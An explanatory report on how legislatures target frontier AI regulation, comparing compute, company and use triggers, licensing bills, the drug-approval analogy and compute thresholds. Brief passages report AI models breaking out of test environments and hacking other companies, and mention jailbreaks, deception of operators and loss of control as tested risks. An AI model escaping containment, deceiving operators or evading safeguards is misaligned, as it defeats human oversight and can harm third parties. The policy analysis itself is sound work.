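# Regulating dangerous AI capabilities or regulating AI developers' practices

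## What can an AI law take as its target?

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Three US states and the European Union have passed such laws, and members of the US Congress have drafted more. The people who write them disagree about whether a law should apply to AI models, to the companies that build them, or to the things people do with them.

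If a company's newest model could break into well-defended computer networks without human help, a legislature might regulate the model by forbidding its release until a government agency has tested it. It might instead regulate the company by setting rules for how it guards the model against theft, how it vets employees with access to the model, and who decides whether the model may run on the company's own systems. Or it might regulate use by writing rules only for whoever runs the model, such as what a bank must check before letting the model probe its defences. In a similar real case in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model reportedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and financial and cybersecurity authorities in several jurisdictions responded within weeks, according to the newsletter techieray.

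*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the usual names for the three options. Model-based regulation covers a model because of a property such as the amount of computation used to build it or its results on a test. Entity-based regulation covers a company because of a property such as its yearly spending on AI research, and usually deals with the company's conduct as a whole. Use-based regulation applies when somebody uses an AI system for a particular purpose, such as hiring or lending. The paper's example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to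 things like a job, insurance or banking services.

Use-based regulation differs from enforcing existing law, a distinction Dean Ball had drawn a year earlier in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. A use-based law restricts a particular use of AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, although a person may lawfully read a colleague's face. At the time, Ball preferred what the post calls conduct-level regulation, which prohibits conduct such as fraud regardless of the technology used. Breaking into a network is already a crime, so on that view the hacking model calls for little new law.

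### Frontier models and training compute

The hacking model worries legislators because it has a dangerous capability, an ability that could contribute to mass harm. Helping to make a biological weapon is the other standard example. Bills set numerical thresholds for the harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping somebody develop or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

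"Frontier model" is harder to define. Broadly, it means a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Toner and Fist, who ran a series of expert workshops on the subject in the summer of 2023, found that people used the term in two ways. Some meant models at the cutting edge, a threshold that rises as the field advances. Others meant any model above a certain level of risk, which would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist thought the moving threshold was more workable for regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also uses a moving threshold, set a year behind the best systems on a broad set of capability tests.

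*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can comply with a rule about a category of product without some way to tell which products are in it. Most legislatures have therefore used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a proxy. Toner and Fist list its advantages: for a given type of model, more training compute goes with more capability; it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify; and because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold automatically excludes small developers.

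The threshold in American law is usually 10^26 operations. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces it to the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had reached it at the time, and the first to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

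### Trigger and duties

Names like "model-based" conflate two decisions a legislature has to make. One is what brings a company under the law (the trigger), and the other is what the law then requires of it (the duties). Ball and Ramakrishnan separate the two, which makes much of the dispute easier to follow. For example, a legislature could cover the company in the hacking case because its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and then require it to screen new employees for spies. The trigger is a fact about a model, but the duty would make sense even if the company had a dozen other models, or were guarding a secret training method rather than a model.

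All four combinations are possible. The upper row of the table comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed both houses before the governor vetoed it. The lower row comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose example trigger is annual spending of more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development.

| | Duties about a particular model | Duties about the company's conduct |
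|---|---|---|
| Trigger: a property of a model | California Legislature, SB 1047: no release of a covered model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | California Legislature, SB 1047: a yearly outside audit, senior staff responsible for compliance, protection for whistleblowers |
| Trigger: a property of a company | Ball and Ramakrishnan: an up-to-date public document, for each publicly available model, on how it is supposed to behave | Ball and Ramakrishnan: a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board |

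SB 1047 falls in both upper cells. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* called it the clearest legislative example of the model-level approach. That fits the bill's trigger much better than its duties, although most of those duties concerned how companies handled covered models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a purer hybrid, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would subject the developer's risky activities generally to regulation, including those unrelated to that model. They prefer a company trigger but consider the hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

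The lower row has only proposals in it because every frontier statute so far starts from training compute, with company size as a second test. The FRONTIER Act, a bill summarised in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, combines rules for developers with powers over single models, so calling it "model-based" or "entity-based" would be uninformative. Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or started to, is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys. A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years must adopt and publish a safety framework, meaning a written policy on how it assesses and handles severe risks, and must undergo a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain an independent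 verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, to assess its safety practices continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a single model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Existing rules suggest that lawmakers can agree on the duties in an AI law without agreeing on what should trigger them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, found that the frameworks converge on what they require. Nearly all call for security measures such as protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and most protect whistleblowers. They differ on whom and what they cover.

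### From licensing to company thresholds

Early proposals tended to favour licensing, which would make it illegal to train, deploy or release a model without prior government approval. In July 2023 a widely read paper by 24 scholars included licences for deploying the riskiest frontier models among its options. It was one of five proposals that Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) later analysed in *AI Governance at the Frontier*. Participants in the workshops that summer were less enthusiastic, because risk management for frontier AI had no mature best practices yet, agencies lacked expertise, and a heavy burden might push developers to build systems that fell outside the rules. Toner and Fist suggested that the government begin with a register of large models, mainly to find out what was going on. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King still proposed licensing in April 2024, in a framework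 under which an oversight body would grant tiered licences based on how a model did in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

SB 1047 came closer to becoming law than any of these. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its cost, and any model reasonably expected to perform about as well. Critics worried that small developers' models would eventually meet that performance standard. In June Wiener dropped the performance clause and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. "We're not looking to cover startups," he told a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

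The cost test meant that the effective compute threshold would rise as computing got cheaper. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. At lower prices, a model has to use more than 10^26 operations to cost that much. According to MultiState, some supporters of regulation complained that adding the test weakened the bill's original intent and its longevity. Although cost is a property of the model, Wiener and the bill's sponsors were using it to pick out a handful of rich companies.

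Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly give the bill's compute threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". The bill counted the total operations used to train a model, not how fast the hardware ran. It used a separate threshold of at least 10^20 operations per second to define the large computing clusters whose operators would have had to screen their customers. A cluster running at exactly that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

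Wiener had turned down requests for licensing, saying that government should not decide which models companies may train. The final bill did not require developers to get anyone's approval. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing the model. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. Critics asked why the bill didn't regulate the use of models instead. Ari Kagan, of the advocacy group Economic Security Project Action, replied that such attacks are already illegal and that existing laws would not stop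 a terrorist organisation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a reason to measure what models can actually do and the second is a reason to regulate use, but neither is a reason to regulate companies.

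That idea gained support in 2025. OpenAI's o1, released in the month of the veto, owed much of its ability to computation it performed while answering, which made training compute seem a weaker guide to capability. In June 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended disclosure and incident reporting, and devoted a chapter to who should bear such obligations. Ball and Ramakrishnan published their case for company triggers in July. California then passed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York followed in March 2026, when amendments to its RAISE Act replaced a $100 million compute-cost test with California's language. The shift towards company triggers has been partial, since both laws still use the compute threshold.

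*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes licensing, which would let only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky systems. It argues that serious harm can follow from what a model can do or from its theft. The FRONTIER Act, which has six original sponsors, three from each party, would set rules for developers in tiers by size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its thresholds are meant to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Colorado's legislators have chosen use-based rules for automated decisions. The law firm Whiteford explains the reasoning in *AI Regulation is Moving from Models to Moments*, noting that one model may both screen job applicants and make promotional videos, and that these uses carry different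 legal risks.

Some legislators want to combine these targets. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a law to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combines that duty of care with a power to block the release of certain models the government judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not yet agreed how far the power should go.

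## How would licensing AI models work, and what is the case for it?

A power to block a model's release, like the one Senate negotiators were discussing in September 2026, is weaker than a licensing requirement because the company can go ahead if officials do nothing. Under licensing, the company has to wait until officials approve. Licensing proposals differ on nearly everything else, including which models need a licence and what a developer has to show to get one.

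*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the paper by 24 scholars, sketched how licences could work but did not draft a law. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make government testing compulsory. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, goes further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime, which would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

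A fourth proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would provide for testing models but not licensing them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft the day before Schiff's announcement, according to Targeted News Service.

| | Which models | Approval or testing comes before | Who tests | What the developer needs to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Models that could have dangerous capabilities | Wide release, and possibly training | The developer and outside experts | A licence, earned by meeting safety standards |
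| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Access for anyone outside the company | The Department of Energy, with outside assessors where feasible | Participation in the testing programme |
| MONITOR Act | The most advanced models | Release | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government standards, and no blocking order from the Commerce Secretary |

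### Which models need approval, and when

A licensing law has to determine which developers need a license before anyone has tested their models. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed covering models that could have dangerous capabilities, even if they turn out not to. They suggested starting with models trained using a very large amount of computation, and admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

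The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better algorithms can produce large gains in capability without a matching rise in training compute. A developer that reached a dangerous capability with less compute than the threshold would stay outside the law until Congress acted.

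Licensing in other industries usually applies when a product goes on sale, and the closest equivalent for AI would be a licence to release a model. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why that might be too late. Thieves could steal the model before its release. Developers use models internally and test them on small groups before wide release, so there may be no clear moment of release. And a company might never release a model, but use it to develop intellectual property that it then sells by other means.

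For these cases, the paper suggests a second licence, for development. A developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. These requirements all concern the company because there is no model to test before training. The paper notes in passing that a government could license either the activity or the entity, and a development licence comes close to licensing the entity. Such a licence has precedents in American law. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens have to register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

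The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers a company as soon as it takes steps to start a training run, and from then on the company must give the department whatever it needs for its tests. But the bill's ban on deployment covers only access outside the company's custody. A developer could use a model internally for years, to write its software or run its research, without breaching that ban. MONITOR's approval requirement also applies at release, while the SAFE AI Act draft would require testing before internal deployment as well.

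The difference began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited similar incidents in a coalition letter asking Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). A licence that applied only at release would do nothing about a model that escapes earlier. Testing before internal deployment may not help either if the model breaks out during the test. A rule on how companies isolate the models they are testing would be more useful in that case, and it would again be a rule about the company.

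### Evidence, testers and the pass mark

Under the 2023 proposal, a developer would apply for a licence with a risk assessment covering the model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is. Outside experts would also scrutinise the model. The results would determine whether the developer could release it freely, with added safeguards, or not at all. The developer would also have to monitor the model after release and repeat the assessment if someone discovered significant new capabilities.

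The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give officials far more information. On request, a developer would have to provide the model's code, training data, weights and details of its architecture. The Department of Energy would run standardised and classified tests, using teams of attackers about as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. The department's methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that it expects people to use. Developers would get a formal report on the risks.

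The tests are meant to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes attacks on critical infrastructure, deception of its operators and loss of control. The bill defines some of these loosely. For example, loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this would cover a chatbot that ignores a word limit.

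The loose wording matters less than it might, because the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests. A company may deploy its model if it participates in the programme and supplies what the department asks for. Nothing in the bill would let the department refuse permission to a company that did both, even if its model failed every test. The bill doesn't define participation or set a deadline for finishing a test, so officials might be able to delay a release by keeping the testing open, but that is much weaker than the power to refuse a licence. The penalty for not cooperating is at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update thinks would hurt even the largest companies. A full year at the minimum comes to $365 million, or about 7% of the $5 billion in revenue that puts a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so a much richer company might be able to afford it.

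The bill is better understood as preparation for licensing. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concluded that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate but creates a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become an active one. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding, a serious gap for a programme that has to employ expert hackers.

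The proposals from December 2026 differ on who should run the tests. MONITOR relies on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Senate negotiators were stuck on the same question in September, as Stan reported, with Senator Amy Klobuchar insisting that developers work with government experts to test their models. Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and don't depend on developers for business. Private verifiers may find it easier to hire specialists. But if developers can choose their verifier, lenient ones will attract customers unless someone else sets the standard.

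An earlier draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the lead sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act, dealt with that by separating the two jobs. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, private verifiers would do the assessing, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would work with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk was acceptable.

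### Refusing and withdrawing permission

Licensing is effective only to the extent that the agency can refuse or revoke licences. In the scheme Anderljung and colleagues describe, a developer would keep its licence only while it could show that it met the standards. They point to banking, where supervisors can revoke a firm's authorisation under certain conditions.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and violations would carry civil penalties. Jacobs described the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues, who consider the draft the strongest of the federal bills, see timing as its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the embedded evaluators are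 among them, the Secretary could stop dangerous models during that time but would have no new way to identify them.

Withdrawal works well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can cut off access in minutes. If the developer has published the weights, the government can forbid further distribution, but everyone who has already downloaded the model still has it.

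### The case for approval before release

Lawsuits and fines can deal with a harm if money can make up for it and the company can afford to pay. Neither would be true of a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help. Anderljung and colleagues present licensing as a way to prevent harm instead of penalizing it afterward, and prevention is the best reason for licensing. This reason is strong for an open-weight model, because nobody can undo its release. For a model that stays on the company's servers, it covers only the harm that happens before anyone notices and shuts the model off. That harm can still be large, because a person who wants instructions for making a pathogen needs to get them only once.

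Licensing also places the burden of proof on the developer, which knows more about the model than the regulator does. The developer chose the training data, has used the model for weeks or months, and knows which safeguards failed. An official who has to prove that the model is dangerous starts without this knowledge. Under licensing, the official can refuse a licence because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe enough. Maloy, a Republican, made this point in favour of the SAFE AI Act when she said that companies should be able to show they had done their homework before wide use. Her bill only partly does this, since it would still be up to the Commerce Secretary to block a dangerous model.

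Other proposals put more of the burden on government. Under the early Obernolte-Trahan draft, even if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general would still have to go to court. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, saying it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was.

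American drug law has tried both defaults. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug was later found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The 1938 rule had kept thalidomide off the American market only because Kelsey was unusually stubborn. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no new drug could be sold without the FDA's approval. The SAFE AI Act's power to block resembles the 1938 rule, while MONITOR's approval requirement resembles the 1962 rule.

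Supporters of testing also like that it judges the product itself. Under a law that only requires safety frameworks, a company can write an excellent framework and still release a dangerous model. The ARI letter objects to letting companies set their own rules at all, and the Washington Examiner piece describes independent verification as a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether the company kept its word. But this is an argument for testing, which a country can require without licences, and a licensing system may involve little testing. Even the FDA mostly reviews trials that manufacturers run and pay for. The SAFE AI Act draft, which has government evaluators work directly on the models, does at least as well as MONITOR on this count.

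### Objections

The longest-standing objection to licensing is that nobody knows what tests a model should have to pass. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules. They thought that licensing the models of the time could be an excessive burden. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in a blueprint for a federal framework on OpenAI's website. The paper said that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits relied on methods that did not yet exist.

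Without an agreed standard, an official can refuse a licence only on instinct and will struggle to defend the refusal in court. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argued that regulators often lack the technical and institutional means to carry out proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing.

The usual reply is that good tests won't appear until someone needs them. Drug companies, for example, had much less reason to run careful trials before approval depended on the results. This is a good argument for compulsory testing, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would start with testing, with licensing recommendations due about a year later. It is a weaker argument for going straight to licences, as MONITOR would, because the agency would be approving or refusing real products while it was still working out what the results meant.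 But if the tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, a company that releases it without a licence is also relying on instinct.

Even good tests would miss some problems. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the article by Guha and colleagues, told lawmakers that testing before release is important but insufficient, and urged them to add reporting of harmful incidents. Biometric Update notes that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no standing system for such reports. The limits of testing are a reason not to treat approval as final, but they aren't an argument against licensing itself, since a licence can require its holder to report incidents and an agency can reopen a case when reports arrive.

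Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, raised a more basic objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that licensing is meant to stop powerful models from spreading, but is likely to fail because training is getting cheaper and can be done in too many places. A developer that ignores the law needs to succeed only once for a model to become widely available. They preferred to strengthen the defences of likely targets, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws.

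Licensing probably can't keep a given capability scarce for ever, but it could still be worthwhile if it delays the capability's spread. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, a few months in which only defenders have it may be enough to fix many of those flaws before attackers get something similar. Licensing and building defences can therefore support each other, provided that defenders use the delay. Delay helps less against biological weapons, because a defence such as a new vaccine may take longer to prepare than a rival developer needs to catch up. Licensing also can't stop a developer outside the country's jurisdiction from publishing its model's weights.

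Licensing may also protect existing licence holders. A large developer can afford a compliance department and a slow approval, while a challenger may run out of money waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor also worried about safety, because if licensing leaves only a few companies, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will affect them all. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when the regulator is competent. They proposed subsidies for smaller developers and precautions against regulatory capture (an agency coming to serve the industry it oversees), such as waiting periods before officials can join companies they regulated. Critics could reasonably point out that several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

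A high threshold partly answers this concern by sparing start-ups, but the burden then falls on a company just as it becomes able to compete with the leaders. The suspicion that incumbents want licensing to protect them from competition fits poorly with Hashim's reporting on Anthropic. Hashim reports that in October 2026 the company was circulating a bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and attributes this to its business interests. If licences protected incumbents so well, one would expect a leading developer to ask for them. However, this is evidence from one company about one draft, and an incumbent that lobbied against licensing could still benefit from it afterwards.

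The last objection is constitutional and applies mainly to published models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If model weights are speech too, a law against publishing them without permission is a prior restraint, which American courts view with great suspicion. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would face this objection because its definition of deployment includes open-source release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required a censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Applied to AI, that rule would move the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator, removing one of the main attractions of licensing.

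Model weights arguably have a weaker claim to be speech than source code does, because people can read source code, but nobody reads billions of numerical weights to learn what a programmer thinks. Courts have also let governments restrict code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did. A law aimed at a model's ability to break into networks could rest on similar reasoning. It would be easier to defend when applied to a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, since that looks more like a service than a publication. The Senate negotiators' draft allows decisions to be challenged in federal court, which would help such a law survive but probably wouldn't be enough by itself if a court treated weights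 as speech.

### How AI compares with medicines

The usual model for licensing AI is drug regulation, under which a company can sell a drug only after proper testing. Anderljung and colleagues mention this parallel. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined it in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments on a product and bases permission to sell it at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly, although better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation could improve the fit.

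AI meets some of the conditions that make approval work for medicines. Few companies can train a frontier model, so an agency would know who its applicants were. These companies know much more about their products than buyers do, and they can run tests before selling anything. They also want to reach the market badly enough that an agency would have real power over them if it could withhold permission.

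Tests of AI models are much less comparable to drug trials. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the harms from AI are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. In a drug trial, by contrast, if 3,000 patients take the drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The inference works because the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in a row, the same arithmetic holds only for requests like those 3,000. An attacker will look for a different kind of request, and may try millions of times.

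Harm from a drug also falls mostly on the person who takes it, and volunteers can consent to that risk in a trial. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI risks may be transmissible, spreading well beyond the first user. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. An agency couldn't run a trial of the final harm, so it has to test an earlier step, such as whether the model gives correct instructions, and then guess how much those instructions add to what an attacker could already do.

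AI most plainly fails the condition that the product be fixed. A pill in the pharmacy has the same active ingredient as the pill in the trial, and the manufacturer needs permission for important changes. An AI developer, however, may update a model every few weeks, and giving the model new tools or more time to work on a problem can change what it can do. Requiring approval for every update would overwhelm the agency, but requiring it for none would soon leave people using something the agency never approved. Carpenter and Ezell also note that responsibility for an AI product is spread over many actors, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a service. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers some of them by including anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but it doesn't specify how much modification is substantial.

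## Can regulators tell which systems are dangerous?

Regulators need a way to identify dangerous models before they can license them or apply milder rules to them. They can measure the computation used to train a model, which is easy but indicates danger only indirectly. They can also test what the model can do, which is more direct but works much better for some dangers than for others.

### Counting training compute

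A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its number of parameters (adjustable weights) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction counts.

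Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the 15 trillion that leading models seemed to use at the time, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Its training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 in American laws and bills. The model would need about 830 billion parameters to reach the American threshold with the same data.

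A regulator can check such a figure against the developer's hardware. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieving 40% of that in practice, performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It could train the model in the example in about 70 days and would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. If a company reported the smaller figure after running the cluster at full capacity for a year, the regulator would have reason to question the report.

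### How fast the threshold goes out of date

Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Institute for Law & AI warns that definitions built on nested proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. The main reason to expect drift here is improving algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software reduces the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The improvement might be a new way of representing word order or a better filter for training data.

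*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, a doubling every 16 months, which matches what OpenAI found in 2020 for image-recognition models. The table shows how much compute a developer would need at each rate to reach a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

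| | Sixfold yearly gain (Ho and colleagues) | Doubling every 16 months (Reason Foundation) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

The compute needed for the capability falls below even the EU's threshold in about 15 months at the faster rate and in more than four years at the slower one. A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time at either rate, but it's hard to say which rate is closer for any particular dangerous capability, partly because such estimates depend on their starting point. If they start from a model whose developer wasted a lot of compute, later models will look very efficient, even if a competitor was nearly as efficient all along.

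This appears to matter even at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). These figures undercut the earlier expectation that leading developers would keep making their training runs bigger. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the academic Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

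In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the statement really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If they did, a 10^26 threshold still covers the models most likely to be dangerous now, but it may miss equivalent models trained with less compute next year.

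Nesov's reply also shows how little outsiders can tell about training compute. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. After the disclosure, Nesov used a quarter of that figure, which is below the threshold.

### What should count?

Part of the difficulty is that the formula above describes only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and developers now improve models in other ways too. After pretraining, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

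Limits based mainly on pretraining can miss capabilities that a model gains in other ways, as a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows. In November 2026 he suggested that each lab adopt limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss has an advantage over compute because a more efficient pretraining method shows up as a lower loss, but it doesn't measure any gains from reinforcement learning.

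Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports how much pretraining measures can miss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from tests with different settings. Kaplan also warned that limits on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might cause its own alignment problems.

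A compute threshold can avoid this mistake by counting both stages. California's statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts all compute used to improve the model before deployment, including compute used to generate artificial training data. But counting reinforcement learning doesn't fix the 10^26 threshold, because Anthropic's figures already include it, according to a clarification on Twitter that backslashN cites.

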